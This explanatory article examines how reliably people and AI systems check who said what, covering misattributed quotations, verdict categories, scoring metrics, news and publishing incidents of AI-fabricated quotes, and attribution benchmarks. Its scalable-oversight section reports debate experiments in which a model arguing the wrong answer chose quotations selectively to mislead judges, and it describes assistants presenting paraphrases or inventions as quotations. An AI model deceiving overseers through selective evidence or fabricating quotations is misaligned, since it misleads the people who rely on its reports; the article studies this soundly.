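# How reliable is AI verification of who said what

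## What checking a quotation involves

Checking a quotation means finding out whether a person said or wrote the words attributed to them. Librarians, editors and fact-checkers trace the words back to a record, such as a book, letter, transcript or recording. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt this too. Given a sentence and a name, a model can search for a source, compare the wording and give a verdict. The verdict's reliability depends on the model and on which of these steps it carried out, because each step can go wrong independently.

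### One line, four questions

Ridley Scott's film *Black Hawk Down* (2001) opens with the line "Only the dead have seen the end of war" and attributes it to Plato. This is a quotation claim, a statement that a named person said or wrote certain words, often with a source and date. Checking it involves four questions, about the speaker (did Plato say it?), the source (where is it recorded?), the wording (are the words exact?) and the use (does the person repeating the line keep its author's meaning?).

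The line "Only the dead have seen the end of war" is wrongly attributed to Plato, though its wording is accurate and people use it in more or less its original sense. In *Did Plato write "Only the dead have seen the end of war"?*, Suzanne (2002), who runs a website on Plato's dialogues, told viewers of the film who wanted the reference that he could not find the line in any of the dialogues. Sylvester (2019), in *Did Plato Say ‘Only The Dead Have Seen The End Of War’?*, reported that the Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service, had found no trace of it in the complete works either. The philosopher George Santayana printed the words in his 1922 book *Soliloquies in England*: "Only the dead are safe; only the dead have seen the end of war." 19FortyFive's *MacArthur Made It Famous, Plato Took the Credit* explains the line as a rebuke to the idea that modern conflict would finally end war,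 and soldiers who repeat it mean something close to that.

A quotation can be credited to the right person but the wrong source. Suzanne mentions a study guide from the US Army's Fort Huachuca that correctly names Santayana but cites a 1953 edition of *The Life of Reason*. According to a note by Bill Thayer, which Suzanne reproduces, the words did reappear in that book, so a reader who followed the reference would find them, though in an edition published thirty-one years after they first appeared. Whether the reference is an error depends on whether it was meant to identify a place where the words appear or the place where they originated. The second is a claim about provenance, the chain from the place where someone meets a quotation back to its first recorded occurrence, and is much harder to establish. Sylvester adds that Santayana may not have coined the phrase.

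The origin of the mistake is also unclear. General Douglas MacArthur credited the line to Plato in a 1962 speech to cadets at West Point, which probably explains its popularity among American soldiers. But Michael Takiff, who was researching the line for a book on war veterans, told Suzanne that it also appears under Plato's name on a wall of the Imperial War Museum in London, and he doubted that it got there through MacArthur.

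Exact wording has to be checked against the record, because memory is unreliable. The political theorist Corey Robin knew that the line was Santayana's but remembered Santayana as having written only "a version of" it. After a commenter corrected him, Robin (2013) admitted in *The False Attribution* that a footnote in his own earlier paper had the exact words. Even copies made from the text can differ in small details. Two scholars who copy out the same passage of the economist John Maynard Keynes differ by a comma after the word "Now". The comparison step has to settle how large a change must be before it matters, but typography alone can carry meaning. The passage contains Keynes's most famous sentence, "In the long run we are all dead". Eich, in *Are we all dead in the long run?*, points out that Keynes italicized its first four words to show that he was using someone else's phrase. Almost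 everyone who repeats the sentence drops the italics.

That same sentence shows how a quotation can have the right speaker, source and wording and still mislead. It comes from a discussion of the quantity theory of money in *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923), where Keynes wrote the theory as n = p(k + rk′). The amount of cash in circulation is n, the price level is p, k and k′ are what the public holds in cash and in bank accounts, and r is the share that banks keep in reserve. If k, k′ and r stay fixed, doubling n doubles p. Keynes granted that this was probably true in the long run, but objected that this long run was "a misleading guide to current affairs", since in practice a change in n also affects the other quantities. Friedrich Hayek later cited the sentence as if it meant that short-run considerations alone should guide policy. Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *A note on Niall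 Ferguson*, says Hayek made up that context, and names several later writers who repeated it without checking the page.

Not everyone agrees that the popular reading is unfair. Lunn (2017), in *Let Us Eat and Drink, for Tomorrow We Die*, goes through the same equation and accepts that the sentence serves a technical purpose there. But he thinks it also expresses a preference for the present over the future that Keynes had held since his student days, and he cites Keynes's biographer, Robert Skidelsky, in support. DeLong, Eich and Lunn agree on what the words are, who wrote them and where. They disagree only about how Keynes used them, and there is no further document that would settle the question.

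### The verdicts, and what "not found" means

A checker has to turn all this into a verdict more specific than true or false. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, has about a dozen ratings, and Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes* lists two made for quotations, "correct attribution" and "misattributed". Five verdicts cover most cases. A quotation is *confirmed* when a record shows the named person using those words. It is *altered* when the record shows the person saying something close to them. It is *misattributed* when the words belong to someone else. It is *fabricated* when there is positive reason to think it was made up, for instance because the cited speech never took place. Language models also produce fabricated quotations. *Not found* means the search ended without settling the matter. The verdict applies to the claim as worded, as Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings*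 says of all its ratings, so the same sentence can be misattributed when credited to Plato and confirmed when credited to Santayana.

None of the five covers how a quotation is used. The Keynes line is still "confirmed" when Hayek uses it, so use has to be judged separately. Some software already does this. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system in which two AI debaters argue over whether a video is a scam. A checker marks a text quotation as verified only if it is an unbroken excerpt of the source it names, and a separate AI judge then decides what the evidence proves.

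The lines between verdicts are partly a matter of convention. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which covers citations of published works rather than quotations, has to draw similar lines. It counts a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. The Plato line has the same kind of error, real words attached to the wrong name, but most fact-checkers would call it misattributed. Anyone comparing error rates across studies has to check these rules first.

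The verdict most open to misreading is "not found". It reports the result of a search, and how much an empty search proves depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose that a checker starts out thinking there is a probability p that the person said the words, and that the search would turn up the record with probability s if they had. After an empty search the probability that they said them is

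p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If p is one half and s is 95%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the quotation is genuine to about 5%. If s is 30%, the probability falls only to 41%, and the checker has learned little. Anyone can search all of Plato's surviving writings, so for them s is close to 1, and Sylvester could reasonably conclude from "no record" that the quotation was false. For someone who wrote thousands of letters and had many unrecorded conversations, s is lower.

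A search can also find nothing even when the source exists. *Verifying Quotations* (Cowell, 2023), a guide for users of Duke University's library, recommends searching for a word or phrase instead of the full sentence, because a misquoted sentence may not match its source. In the study of fake citations, an automated verifier had a similar problem. It agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish a citation that does not exist from one that was missing from the sources it searched.

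Sometimes the source of a quotation turns up years later and points to a different person. The blog post *True, but did Einstein say it?* (2009) asked whether any reader could source a line that a poster credited to Albert Einstein. An update in March 2015 reported that the website Quote Investigator urged people to credit William Bruce Cameron, who had used the line in a 1963 book. A source that has apparently been found can also turn out to be wrong. After Donald Trump quoted a "proverb", several news outlets corrected him and named a Nigerian poet as the author. Quartz's *Like Donald Trump, you may be misattributing your favorite quotes or proverbs* later withdrew that correction, because the line came from a poem that American newspapers had printed nearly a century before. Repeated copies of a quotation don't show who said it. Russell Sage College's *quashed quotatoes* gives the example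 of a line about Wonderland that Lewis Carroll never wrote. Anyone who looked it up online would find it under Carroll's name on greeting cards, posters and wooden signs, which would seem to confirm that he wrote it.

A verifier, meaning the system, model or person giving the verdict, therefore needs a way to decline, called an abstention. The fact-checking program in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), which handles factual claims in general, accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" from its AI judge only if the judge has marked at least one passage as evidence for that verdict with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

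### Quotations as a test of scalable oversight

AI safety researchers also care about this kind of checking because, as AI systems take on work that is too long or too specialised for their supervisors to follow, someone still has to tell good output from bad. Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided, often with help from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and co-authors, who wanted to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. By 2022 the usual definition had shifted to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills involved. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the aim as using AI "to extend the reach of human judgement".

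Such a method is hard to test, because if nobody can check the answers, nobody can tell whether it worked. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used an approach proposed by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task at which the model beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end. In one of the two trials, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, with help from a chatbot that could make mistakes. Across both trials, people with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points. Only four people's results counted in each trial, and the questions tested comprehension and exam knowledge, not quotations.

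Quotations suit this design. The record can take the place of the expert, because people and models give their verdicts without seeing it and the researcher checks those verdicts against it afterwards. This works even when the quoted words are pure opinion. Snopes' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that with opinion pieces the site tries to verify only who wrote them, since nothing else about them can be objectively true or false. Checking quotations also takes people time that AI help could save. False quotations are also hard to spot from their wording alone, because an invented sentence can be as well written as a real one.

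Oversight researchers have built quotation checks into their experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models argued about a story that the judge could not read, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. AI judges did worse when the arguments had no quotations, since the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. But some AI judges gave weight to unverified quotations even after being told not to. Human judges had trouble with genuine quotations, because a single model arguing for the wrong answer could often pick ones that seemed to support its case and leave out those that would undermine it. In that set-up, 74% of the human judges' mistakes involved failing to get the key evidence from the model. The models dated from 2023, and newer ones may quote more reliably,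 but an exact match still doesn't show that a quotation is used fairly.

The test is limited because much of the work that worries safety researchers has no record to consult afterwards. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, notes that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often do open-ended work that lacks the step-by-step right answers found in mathematics. Success on one kind of task also may not carry over to another. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that combining human and AI ratings improved the checking of factual claims. When *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tried the idea on a wider range of work, simply combining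 the two gained 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. A good result on quotations is therefore best read as evidence about problems where a record exists. The question of use is the exception, and may be the most informative part of the test, because experts can have the page in front of them and still disagree, as with Keynes.

### Scoring a verifier

Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are treated as the correct answers. In a hypothetical test, the verifier passes or rejects each of 100 quotations, 20 of which are false.

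| | Reference label: false | Reference label: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejects | 16 | 8 (false alarms) | 24 |
| Verifier passes | 4 (misses) | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A miss is a false quotation that the verifier passes, and a false alarm is a correct one that it rejects. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference label: (16 + 72) / 100, or 88%. Precision is the share of rejections that are right, 16 / 24 or 67%. Recall is the share of false quotations that the verifier catches, 16 / 20 or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

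F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 73%.

Accuracy flatters a lazy verifier. One that passed everything would score 80% here without catching a single false quotation, simply because the base rate, the share of false items among all those checked, is only 20%. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, allows for this:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.88. Expected agreement is what two labellers would reach if each kept their own totals but assigned the labels at random. Both would say "false" with probability 0.24 × 0.20 and "correct" with probability 0.76 × 0.80, for a total of 0.656. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65. The lazy verifier's kappa is exactly 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The same formula works for two human checkers.

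Precision, recall and F1 also depend on which class the researcher is trying to detect. The figures above treat false quotations as the target. If correct quotations are the target, the same 100 verdicts give an F1 of 92%, while accuracy and kappa do not change.

A study also needs a rule for counting abstentions. Suppose that six of the eight false alarms were "not found" answers that the researcher had counted as rejections. Excluding those six raises precision from 67% to 89% and accuracy from 88% to 94%, although the verifier's answers have not changed. The scores now cover only 94 of the 100 cases, and they mean little unless that number is reported with them.

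## How language models produce false quotations

People misquoted one another long before AI, as the Plato line shows, but language models have made it easier because they can write a convincing sentence on request and attribute it to a real person. Researchers call fluent output with no basis in fact a hallucination. In a hallucinated attribution, the model supplies words, a speaker or a source without any basis in a record. Hallucination also affects checking, because many verifiers are themselves language models and can invent a source that seems to confirm a false quotation.

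### Why a model makes up words

A language model uses the text so far, including the user's question, to calculate a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If someone asks what the technology journalist Kara Swisher has written about AI and ethics, a likely continuation is a sentence in the style of a technology columnist, in quotation marks. The model generates the quotation marks in the same way as the words, and nothing in this procedure requires the quoted words to match anything Swisher wrote.

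A language model sometimes reproduces a quotation exactly because it has memorised the passage. In training, developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. Those settings cannot store the whole collection word for word. A model tends to memorise passages that occur many times, such as "In the long run we are all dead", and to retain only the gist, or nothing, of a remark that someone made once in a radio interview. It can also learn errors that are repeated often. If "Only the dead have seen the end of war" appears under Plato's name far more often than under Santayana's, a model can learn the right words with the wrong name.

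Partial memory is a problem because every word of a quotation has to be right. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of getting each word of a 25-word sentence right, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole sentence is exact is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

A model could avoid the error by abstaining, but common ways of training and testing models discourage that. Take a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right expects 0.1 points from a guess and none from an abstention, so a model tuned to score well on this test will always guess. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess that has probability p of being right pays only when

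p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c).

If a test gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer and minus three for a wrong answer, a model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Training can reward guessing even without a formal test if the people who rate the model's answers prefer a confident quotation to an admission of ignorance.

Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, makes a broader version of this argument in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. He calls language models "plausibility engines" and says their creators optimise for goals such as speed, user satisfaction and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. That is an expert's opinion, but assistants do seem reluctant to decline questions. Members of the European Broadcasting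 Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, put 3,113 news questions to four AI assistants in 2025. The assistants refused only 17, or 0.5%, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In an earlier BBC study the figure was 3%.

Giving the model the source helps, since it no longer has to rely on memory. But a chatbot usually still writes its answer token by token, and it may paraphrase when the user wants exact words, unless its designers have added a mechanism that guarantees them. Steven Rosenbaum, an American media entrepreneur, described this failure in an interview with Lasica (2026), *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*. He would give ChatGPT a transcript, ask for five good quotes and get back some that were not in it. When he objected, the chatbot apologised and offered to find real ones. The interview appeared on 12 May 2026, the day Rosenbaum's book *The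 Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* was published, and six days later he admitted that the book contained made-up quotations.

### The errors by type

The New York Times found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it reviewed. The version syndicated in the Miami Herald, *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several in enough detail to show that they were wrong in different ways.

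Some of the quotations were entirely invented. The book quotes Swisher as writing that the most sophisticated language model is "like a mirror", but she told the Times that she "never said that". It also credits two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who said that neither is in her book and that both are wrong as psychology. One of them refers to integrating "emotional and social signals", but Barrett holds that signals are not emotional or social until the brain makes them so. The invented sentence contradicts her view, but it sounds like a psychologist writing about emotion, so an editor who didn't know her work would have had no reason to question it.

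The speaker can be invented too. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, named five nonexistent EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted in the previous two months. After the EFF contacted the site, the site ran a story quoting an EFF executive director who doesn't exist either. In its post, which Techdirt republished, the EFF treats AI as the likely cause but doesn't establish that it was.

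A real quotation can be attributed to the wrong source. Rosenbaum's book quotes Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, and cites her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. Broussard did say the words, but in a 2023 interview with the radio programme *Marketplace Tech*, so a search of the cited book alone would not find them.

A paraphrase or summary inside quotation marks is harder to classify. *The Future of Truth* quotes Lee McIntyre, a research fellow at Boston University, on efforts to undermine truth. McIntyre confirmed that he had used the phrase "a form of ideological supremacy", but said that he had not used the rest verbatim, including the claim that falsehood serves "to displace truth as a societal value". He accepted the idea, telling the Times that one might say that about his work "without the quotation marks".

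The Times had made a similar mistake itself a month earlier. Its article of 14 April 2026 on the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, quoted a March speech by the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre. In it, Poilievre supposedly called members of his party who had defected to Carney's "turncoats" and told them to resign their seats that night. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) recounts how a reader named Iris looked through Poilievre's March speeches, could not find the line and asked the reporter about it on the social network Bluesky the next day. The Times corrected the article on 1 May. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), it described the remark as "an A.I.-generated summary of his views" that AI had "rendered as a quotation".

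According to a Times spokesperson, the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool supplied purported transcript quotes with links to a video of a speech, so the reporter could have checked the quotation. The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to throw out a member who switches parties, which is different from demanding immediate resignation. The note adds that he didn't call anyone a turncoat in that speech. If the tool was summarising that speech, it changed his meaning as well as his words.

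In the case of Ars Technica, a technology news site, the reporter alone may have confused a paraphrase with a quotation. Benj Edwards was writing about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had blogged about an attack on him by what he took to be an AI agent. In a statement in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, Edwards says he was working with a fever when he tried to use an AI tool to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with a paraphrase, and put it in the article as Shambaugh's words without checking the blog. He does not say whether ChatGPT presented the paraphrase as a quotation.

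404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that one of the false quotations was a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Ars Technica withdrew the article on 13 February 2026, the day it appeared, and later dismissed its reporter, Edwards, according to Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026).

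Checkers would not give all three of these cases the same verdict. They could call McIntyre's quotation altered, since part of it is genuine and he accepts the rest as a fair account of his thinking. No known original comes close to Poilievre's, so most checkers would call it fabricated, even though the Times describes it as a summary. Readers may learn little from the verdict about how the error arose.

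A model can also alter a genuine quotation. In an example from the EBU, Radio France staff asked Google's assistant Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as saying "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non" ("it's not a Nazi hello, no, no"). Radio France's transcript has "c'était pas un « coucou nazi »". Gemini had changed the past tense to the present, restored the "ne" that French speakers usually drop in conversation, and added "non, non". It linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained neither version.

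### How the quotations in *The Future of Truth* got through

Rosenbaum says that AI altered quotations in his book in a similar way during editing. The Times asked the people quoted in the book about their quotations, and their replies are good evidence that particular quotations were false. The total number of errors and the explanation for them come from Rosenbaum, not from the Times's reporting.

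Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the Times, contacted Rosenbaum on Sunday 17 May about a quotation credited to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. On Monday night Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes". He said he had used ChatGPT and Claude in the research, writing and editing, as the book's acknowledgments disclosed. He also said he took full responsibility. The Times published its report the next day.

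Rosenbaum (2026) gave his own account that October in a Fortune article, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*. By then the count had risen from a handful to 26 quotations that "didn't hold up under scrutiny". They had remained in the book through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He maintains that he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language.

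He offers two explanations. The first is that the early hallucinations were easy to spot: web addresses that led nowhere, false identification numbers for academic papers, and quotes that had no source. These were caught, while some errors that read cleanly survived. This is plausible. If editing removes only the obvious errors, the ones that remain are all hard to see, and a reader who finds no broken links may trust the manuscript more than they should.

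The other explanation is that AI "fixed" some real quotations, so a quotation could have been correct when someone checked it and wrong by the time the book went to print. Language models rewrite sentences when users ask them to refine a passage, and quotation marks don't reliably stop them. But the published examples give this explanation little support. Nothing in Swisher's reply suggests that the quotation began as something she had said, and Barrett's two quotations don't look like polished versions of real ones. McIntyre's fits better because its first half is genuine. Confirming the explanation would take drafts that show a correct quotation before an AI edit and a changed one after it.

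The total is also uncertain. Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the page for a podcast interview with him in November, counts about 20 "AI-fabricated" quotes and says that some 30 people who worked on the book missed them. The two counts may differ because a quotation can be faulty without being fabricated, as Broussard's was. Calculating an error rate from either count would require the number of quotations in the whole book, which is not the same as its more than 400 citations.

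Editors and proofreaders mostly work on the text in front of them. Rosenbaum says that his challenged citations, but thirty people and five rounds of checking can still miss an invented quotation if nobody opens the source and looks for the words. Rosenbaum has since paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition, for which he confirmed Swisher's new quotation with her by text message. On the podcast, he advised clicking every link that an AI tool supplies and confirming that the exact words appear on the page. The same step would have exposed the false quotations at the Times and Ars Technica, where the reporters had access to the speech or the blog post.

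### How often it happens

Cases like these can't show how common false quotations are, because they are found only when someone checks. The best measurement of the rate comes from a BBC study published in February 2025. The BBC gave ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them questions about the news, telling them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the answers and found that 13% of the quotes sourced from BBC articles were either altered or not in the article, as Nieman Lab reports. This figure is a share of the quotes, so answers without quotes do not affect it.

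The EBU and the BBC repeated the exercise on a larger scale in May and June 2025, with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. They judged the accuracy of direct quotes and facts separately, but the study's headline accuracy figure combines the two and includes answers that contain no quotations.

| Study | What it counts | Result |
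|---|---|---|
| BBC, February 2025 (Nieman Lab) | Quotes sourced from BBC articles | 13% altered or not in the article |
| BBC, February 2025 (Nieman Lab) | All answers | 51% had a significant problem of some kind |
| BBC and EBU, 2025 (EBU) | All answers | 45% had a significant problem of some kind |
| BBC and EBU, 2025 (EBU) | All answers | 20% had a significant accuracy problem, in facts or quotes |
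| BBC and EBU, 2025 (EBU) | All answers | 31% had a significant sourcing problem |

The difference between the 13% and the 20% does not show that quotations got worse. Suppose that 13% of an assistant's quotations are false and that an answer contains three quotations. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.87³, or 34%. If only half of all answers contain quotations, and each of those contains three, then 17% of all answers contain a false quotation. The error rate for the same assistant could therefore be 13%, 34% or 17%, depending on whether it is measured per quotation, per answer with quotations, or across all answers.

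The 13% is the most useful of these figures for checking quotations because it can serve as a base rate. The hypothetical verifier in the scoring example caught 80% of false quotations and wrongly rejected 10% of correct ones. If it checked 100 quotations from a 2025 assistant, 13 of them false, it would catch about ten of the false ones and reject about nine correct ones. Only 54% of its rejections would be right, down from 67% in the original example, and about 3% of the quotations it passed would be false.

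The 13% figure may not apply to current systems. Between the two studies, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results fell from 51% to 37% within months, and models have improved a great deal since then. The later study also used the free versions of the assistants, which are not the most capable ones. The products differed widely, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% for each of the other three. The broadcasters also have a stake in the findings because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, although they did publish their method and the improvement.

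There is less data on how often people who write with AI publish false quotations. An investigation described in the Columbia Journalism Review found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotes in 15 of 53 posts (28%) in the newsletter of Peter Vandermeersch, a veteran journalist at the publisher Mediahuis. Vandermeersch blamed hallucinations. The 28% is a share of posts rather than quotations. It also comes from one writer whose work had already drawn suspicion, so it can't be generalized to other journalists.

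The problem also occurs in court filings, though invented cases get much of the attention there, rather than false quotations from real ones. In June 2026 Techdirt reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had cited fake cases in a court filing and then submitted a corrected brief that contained more of them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. It records problems that judges and opposing lawyers notice, but we can't use it to work out what share of filings contain a false quotation, because nobody counts the sound filings that lawyers drafted with AI or the false quotations that no one in court looked up.

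## Naming the speaker

A language model can identify who said something from its training, or by finding the name in a document such as a novel, a news article or a transcript. Researchers call both tasks "quote attribution", but the error rates are very different. In tests published in 2026, the best models named the author of about a quarter of isolated quotations from training alone, while the best system for novels picked the right speaker 94.5% of the time.

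### Recalling a name from memory

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, measured recall with AttriBench, a set of quotations designed to show whether models credit some groups of authors more reliably than others. The half-million quotations the researchers started from came mostly from White and male authors, and the White men were also the most famous group on average. Because models recall famous people better, a raw comparison would have mixed up the effects of fame with those of race and gender.

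To separate them, the researchers used the number of Google results for an author's name as a measure of fame. For each Black woman in the collection, they looked for a White woman, a Black man and a White man with about as many results, and took the same number of quotations from each. This "intersectional" set has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors. A second set of similar size balances Black, White, Asian and Latino authors in the same way, without regard to gender.

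Eleven models received quotations of 5 to 30 words and had to identify each one's author. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, getting about 25–27% right on the intersectional set and 21–23% on the other set. Several models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored below 10%.

For a verifier, the wrong answers matter more than the low score. GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the intersectional quotations and the right name for 26.7%, so it named the wrong person for about 60%. A verifier that rejected a quotation whenever GPT-5.1 recalled a different name from the one in the claim would wrongly reject about 60% of these quotations when they were correctly attributed.

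Checking a claim should be easier than this, because the claim already contains a name. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, give some idea of how much a list of candidates helps, though they tested whole texts, not quotations. Without web access, Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. Neither study tested the yes-or-no question that a verifier has to answer, which is whether a particular person said something.

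In AttriBench's intersectional set, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 points more accurate for White men than for any other group. All 11 models did significantly better on White men than on everyone else, and accuracy was lowest for Black women. Fame doesn't seem to explain this, since the researchers matched the authors on fame, measured by Google results. That measure is rough, because a common name collects results about other people, but counting the names in a large collection of training text ranked the authors similarly.

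The cause of the gap is still unknown. The researchers tested whether quotations by Black authors appear online less often with the author's name attached. They searched for the exact words of 3,188 quotations together with the name, and the median number of results was between 30 and 36 in all four groups, so this doesn't explain the gap either.

### What the recall scores leave out

AttriBench measures memory, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a verifier would do if it could search the web for a source. The researchers also switched reasoning off, except in one model that allowed only a low setting. Reasoning is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, and it can help with half-remembered facts. Desai and colleagues found this when they asked models to name the Reddit accounts behind comments. On accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar,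 its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. On accounts it knew very well, accuracy was close to 90% at every setting. Current models with reasoning on would therefore probably beat the AttriBench scores, especially on less famous authors.

The reference labels come from a collection of quotations, which can contain misattributions. Berman and colleagues checked 200 quotations by hand and found two with the wrong author. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 3%, but even that would be far too low to explain the models' scores. The researchers also dropped any quotation that the collection listed under more than one author. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes disputed quotations, which are the ones people most need to check.

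A model that hasn't memorized a quotation may still guess who would have said something like it. This can work for long texts by well-known writers. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 43% of recent stories longer than 4,000 words, but only 14% of those under 500 words, and most quotations are much shorter than 500 words.

Style is also easy to fake. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users, then asked the same model who had written them. It attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real person for 74 (45%) of the 166 users whom it both rated as familiar and recognised from their real comments. A verifier that relied on style could pass an invented quotation because it sounds like the person named.

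A model's stated confidence can help determine when it should abstain. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right author 87% of the time. Only a quarter of its answers reached that level, so a verifier with this cut-off would abstain on most texts.

### Leaving the author out

AttriBench also measures what it calls suppression, which means leaving out a quotation's author when the prompt does not explicitly ask for one. It asks each model to briefly summarise the context in which a quotation was written. In one version, the prompt contains only the quotation, and an answer counts as suppression if it names nobody. In the other, the prompt also lists five quotations with their authors, including the one in question, and an answer counts as suppression if it fails to give the right name.

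| Model | Author supplied? | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 54.4% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 29.1% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 15.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.6% |

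Across all 11 models, suppression on the intersectional set ranged from 26% to 82% when the models weren't given the author and from 0.4% to 26% when they were. A model that can't recall who said something is right not to name anyone, so the rates without the author partly reflect the gap in recall and are hard to interpret.

When given the author, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no difference between the four groups, while Llama 4 Maverick still omitted Black women much more often than White men. On the second set of quotations, however, GPT-5.1 failed to name 12.1% of Asian authors but only 4.2% of White ones. The researchers ran the two expensive models on only 1,200 quotations per set in this version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

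Suppression is easy to prevent. When the models were given the author, they were almost always right if the prompt asked who wrote the quotation, or even if it only added "mentioning the author if relevant". Verifiers ask for the name anyway, so the problem affects them less than it affects people reading AI summaries, who have no attribution to check when a quotation appears without a name.

### Reading the speaker off the page

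When a document identifies the speaker, the software has to connect the words to the right person. Researchers have studied this most in novels, where they distinguish three kinds of quotation. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a passage from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. The table gives the accuracy of two systems on 22 English novels.

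| How the narrator gives the speaker | Example | Llama 3 8B | Best 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | "As soon as ever Mr. Bingley comes, my dear," said Mrs. Bennet | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| By a pronoun or noun | "'Tis an etiquette I despise," said he | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Not at all | "No, no. You forced me into visiting him last year" | 81.8% | 89.3% |
| All quotations | | 89.8% | 94.5% |

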